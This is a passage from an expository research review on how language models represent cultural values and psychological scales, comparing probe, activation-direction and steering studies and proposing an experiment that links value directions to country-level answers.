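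The similarities between the 16 directions correlated with the students' correlations at 0.66 in the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B, 0.42 in Qwen 7B and 0.37 in Llama 8B. In the seven base models, the correlation never exceeded 0.14. Hsu and colleagues picked the layer with the best match for each model, which inflates these correlations. At a fixed depth, the correlation fell to 0.51 for Qwen 14B and 0.29 for Qwen 7B. Similar item wording explains part of the pattern in some questionnaires, but it explained almost none of it here.

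Hsu and colleagues also gave a model a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it an item from another. They recorded the model's activations just before it answered and trained probes on them to predict the student's real answers. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, 78 of 96 predictions of subscale scores were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.29.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose lonely students tend to be less extraverted, and the activations contain only a copy of each student's answers about extraversion. A probe trained on students' real loneliness scores will learn the connection even if the model never makes it. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the probe with an ordinary regression on the answers in the prompt.

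The probes also give evidence on whether the excess coherence of simulated answers exists inside the model. Correlations between the probes' predictions were 1.38 to 1.77 times as strong as those among the students, while correlations between the models' actual answers were 0.52 to 1.53 times as strong. But when Hsu and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with known correlations, it exaggerated those too, by up to about half when the data were noisy. After a rough correction, the excess was between −0.09 and 0.66, and it was largest for the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B. Some of the exaggeration is therefore probably present before that model answers, but in the smaller models it may come entirely from the probe.

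The grades of evidence can differ widely in base models. Probes recovered the students' correlations from the base Qwen 14B about as well as from the instruction-tuned version, but the match for its directions was only 0.13. The base model also exaggerated correlations in its answers by a factor of 1.28, so this exaggeration evidently doesn't require well-arranged directions.

Hsu and colleagues say they have not shown that the directions mediate the answers, meaning that the model uses them to get from one questionnaire to another. Across the 14 models, those with better-arranged directions exaggerated more in their answers, with a correlation of 0.68, but anything that improves both could produce this. The steering experiments were exploratory. In one run on Llama 8B, pushing on one subscale changed the others in a pattern that correlated at 0.28 with the human correlations. A run with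 the directions described above gave 0.14, which wasn't statistically significant, and the results depended on the layer and the method.

### Why the two studies disagree about base models

Abootorabi and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakens the arrangement of values, while Hsu and colleagues found that it creates the arrangement of psychological scales, at least in larger models. Chance is unlikely to explain this contrast because both groups report clear differences, but they measured different things.

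| | Abootorabi and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 20 values | 16 subscales, mostly of mood, empathy and personality |
| Texts compared | An answer that expresses the value and a neutral one | Text the model writes after a prompt with high or low questionnaire answers |
| Standard of comparison | Ideal circle | Correlations among 272 students |
| Base model | 0.46 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.13 (Qwen 2.5 14B) |
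| Instruction-tuned version | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The texts seem the most likely cause. In the study of values, the model only has to read an argument that expresses a value, such as concern for nature, and base models have read many such arguments. In the Taiwanese study, the model has to turn a long list of numerical answers into a character and then stay in character while describing a weekend. Instruction tuning trains models for tasks like this. A base model may ignore the list and describe any weekend, in which case the difference between the high and low conditions is mostly noise. Hsu and colleagues do report that the directions were unreliable in the smaller models.

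On this reading, a base model can represent how values relate in text without using that knowledge when it role-plays a person. Tuning then improves the role-play but somehow makes the representation of the arguments less distinct. The standard of comparison could also matter, since a model might follow Schwartz's ideal circle closely and real students' answers poorly, or the reverse. The finding on values comes from one base model and its tuned version, while the Taiwanese study covers seven such pairs. Applying both methods to the same models and constructs would show whether the findings conflict.

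Neither study prompted with countries, but the Taiwanese study is closer to country prompting because the model has to take on a described identity and answer accordingly.

### Countries and the axes of the cultural map

For each scenario in CultureLens, Arif and colleagues named the country in the prompt and recorded the model's activations just before it began its advice. They averaged the activations over each country's scenarios to get one vector per country. For the 43 countries in both CultureLens and the World Values Survey, they then compared the distances between these vectors with the distances between the countries in the survey. The correlation was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen 3.5 27B.

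In these three models, countries with similar survey answers tend to have similar activations. This doesn't favour value dimensions over recall. A model that had stored separate facts about Sweden and Norway would also represent them similarly, because most of the facts are similar. So would a model that represented only wealth, religion or location. The vectors also reflect the scenarios, which differ by country, and countries with similar customs will have similar scenarios. Using the same scenarios for all 43 countries would remove this problem.

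Another of their measurements compares activations on the same scenarios with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed the activations least in all three models, and naming the other English-speaking countries also changed them less than naming most countries did. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across 75 countries. These results fit the behavioural evidence that the models start from English-speaking norms, but the measurement captures only how far the activations move, not whether they move along a value dimension.

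Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to move models along the two axes of the cultural map. They turned the map's ten indicators into 600 everyday dilemmas. In one, a company wants to replace religious holidays with ones that employees choose, and the model must support or oppose the plan. They used half of the dilemmas to derive a steering vector for each axis and the other half to test the vectors. The dilemmas named no countries, which matters because a vector that separates Swedish from Nigerian text might just encode which country is meant.

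The vectors moved all three models, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters, in both directions along the map. But for every unit the models moved along the intended axis, they also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other.

Dang and colleagues note that the axes are also correlated among countries, at 0.474, and suggest that the models mirror a real dependency. This correlation isn't directly comparable with the models' movement along the other axis, but if the axes are about equally spread out, a country one unit higher on one axis should be only about 0.47 units higher on the other. The axes therefore appear to be more tightly coupled in the models' answers than among countries, which resembles the excess coherence of simulated respondents. This would be a problem for a country like China, whose secular values don't come with equally strong self-expression values. Llama did better when the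 prompt also described a country's typical survey answers, with its movement along the other axis falling from 0.72 to 0.53 units.

Steering combined with these descriptions also brought the models closer to the surveyed positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. This is useful for getting a model to give Danish answers, for example, but it doesn't show how the model produces them without steering. The researchers chose the steering strength to minimise the distance to the target country. The test dilemmas also covered the same ten indicators as the dilemmas used to build the vectors, so the study doesn't test whether the vectors carry over to other opinions.

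### An experiment that would link directions to country answers

Dang and colleagues did change a value direction while the prompt named a country, but they used it to bring the model's answers closer to the survey. None of these studies tested whether the differences a model itself produces between countries depend on such a direction. Most of the tools for that test already exist. A researcher could build a direction v for each axis from texts that name no country, as Dang and colleagues did, and scale it to length 1. Prompting the model with "Sweden" and then "Nigeria" gives activations a_S and a_N, and each country's position along the direction is the dot product a · v. If the model uses the dimension, these positions should follow the surveyed ones across many countries, including China.

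The next step is to give Sweden a different position while leaving everything else about its activations alone:

a′ = a_S + t · (a_N · v − a_S · v) · v

With t = 1, Sweden gets Nigeria's position, and with t = 0.5 it moves halfway. The invented model from the beginning places Sweden at +1 and Nigeria at −1 on a single scale, so halfway is 0. The model's answer for Sweden should then fall from 74% to 38% on abortion and from 63% to 38% on trust, while the share choosing obedience should rise from 7% to 32.5%. Each item should change in proportion to its loading, so an item with no loading shouldn't change.

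A model that looks up Swedish answers in a table should keep giving them, since the prompt still says Sweden and the rest of its activations still represent Sweden. If v accidentally encoded the country's identity, the answers might suddenly switch to Nigerian ones at some value of t, even on items unrelated to the axis. Intermediate answers at t = 0.5 would therefore be more informative than the answers after a full swap.

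The most convincing items would be ones from outside the map that no survey has published, with loadings estimated later from human answers. Shifting the activations by the same amount along random directions would show how much any disturbance affects the answers. Removing the value direction would also help, because shifting activations along it shows only that the model can respond to it. If the differences between countries remained after the removal, the model would have another way of producing them.

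Arif and colleagues used an intervention of this kind to stop Llama and Gemma from using a false custom stated in the prompt. In scenarios the models had got right from the country's name alone, the intervention raised the share of correct advice from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma. The models still had their knowledge of the country, but the prompt overrode it. The same approach could test whether that knowledge affects the models' answers through a value dimension.

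A direction for national wealth, built from texts about rich and poor places, should go through the same procedure. If replacing Sweden's value on the wealth direction with Nigeria's changes the answers on obedience and divorce just as much, and changing the value direction has no further effect when wealth is held fixed, then the model is estimating opinions from wealth, even though its answers line up along the axes of the map.
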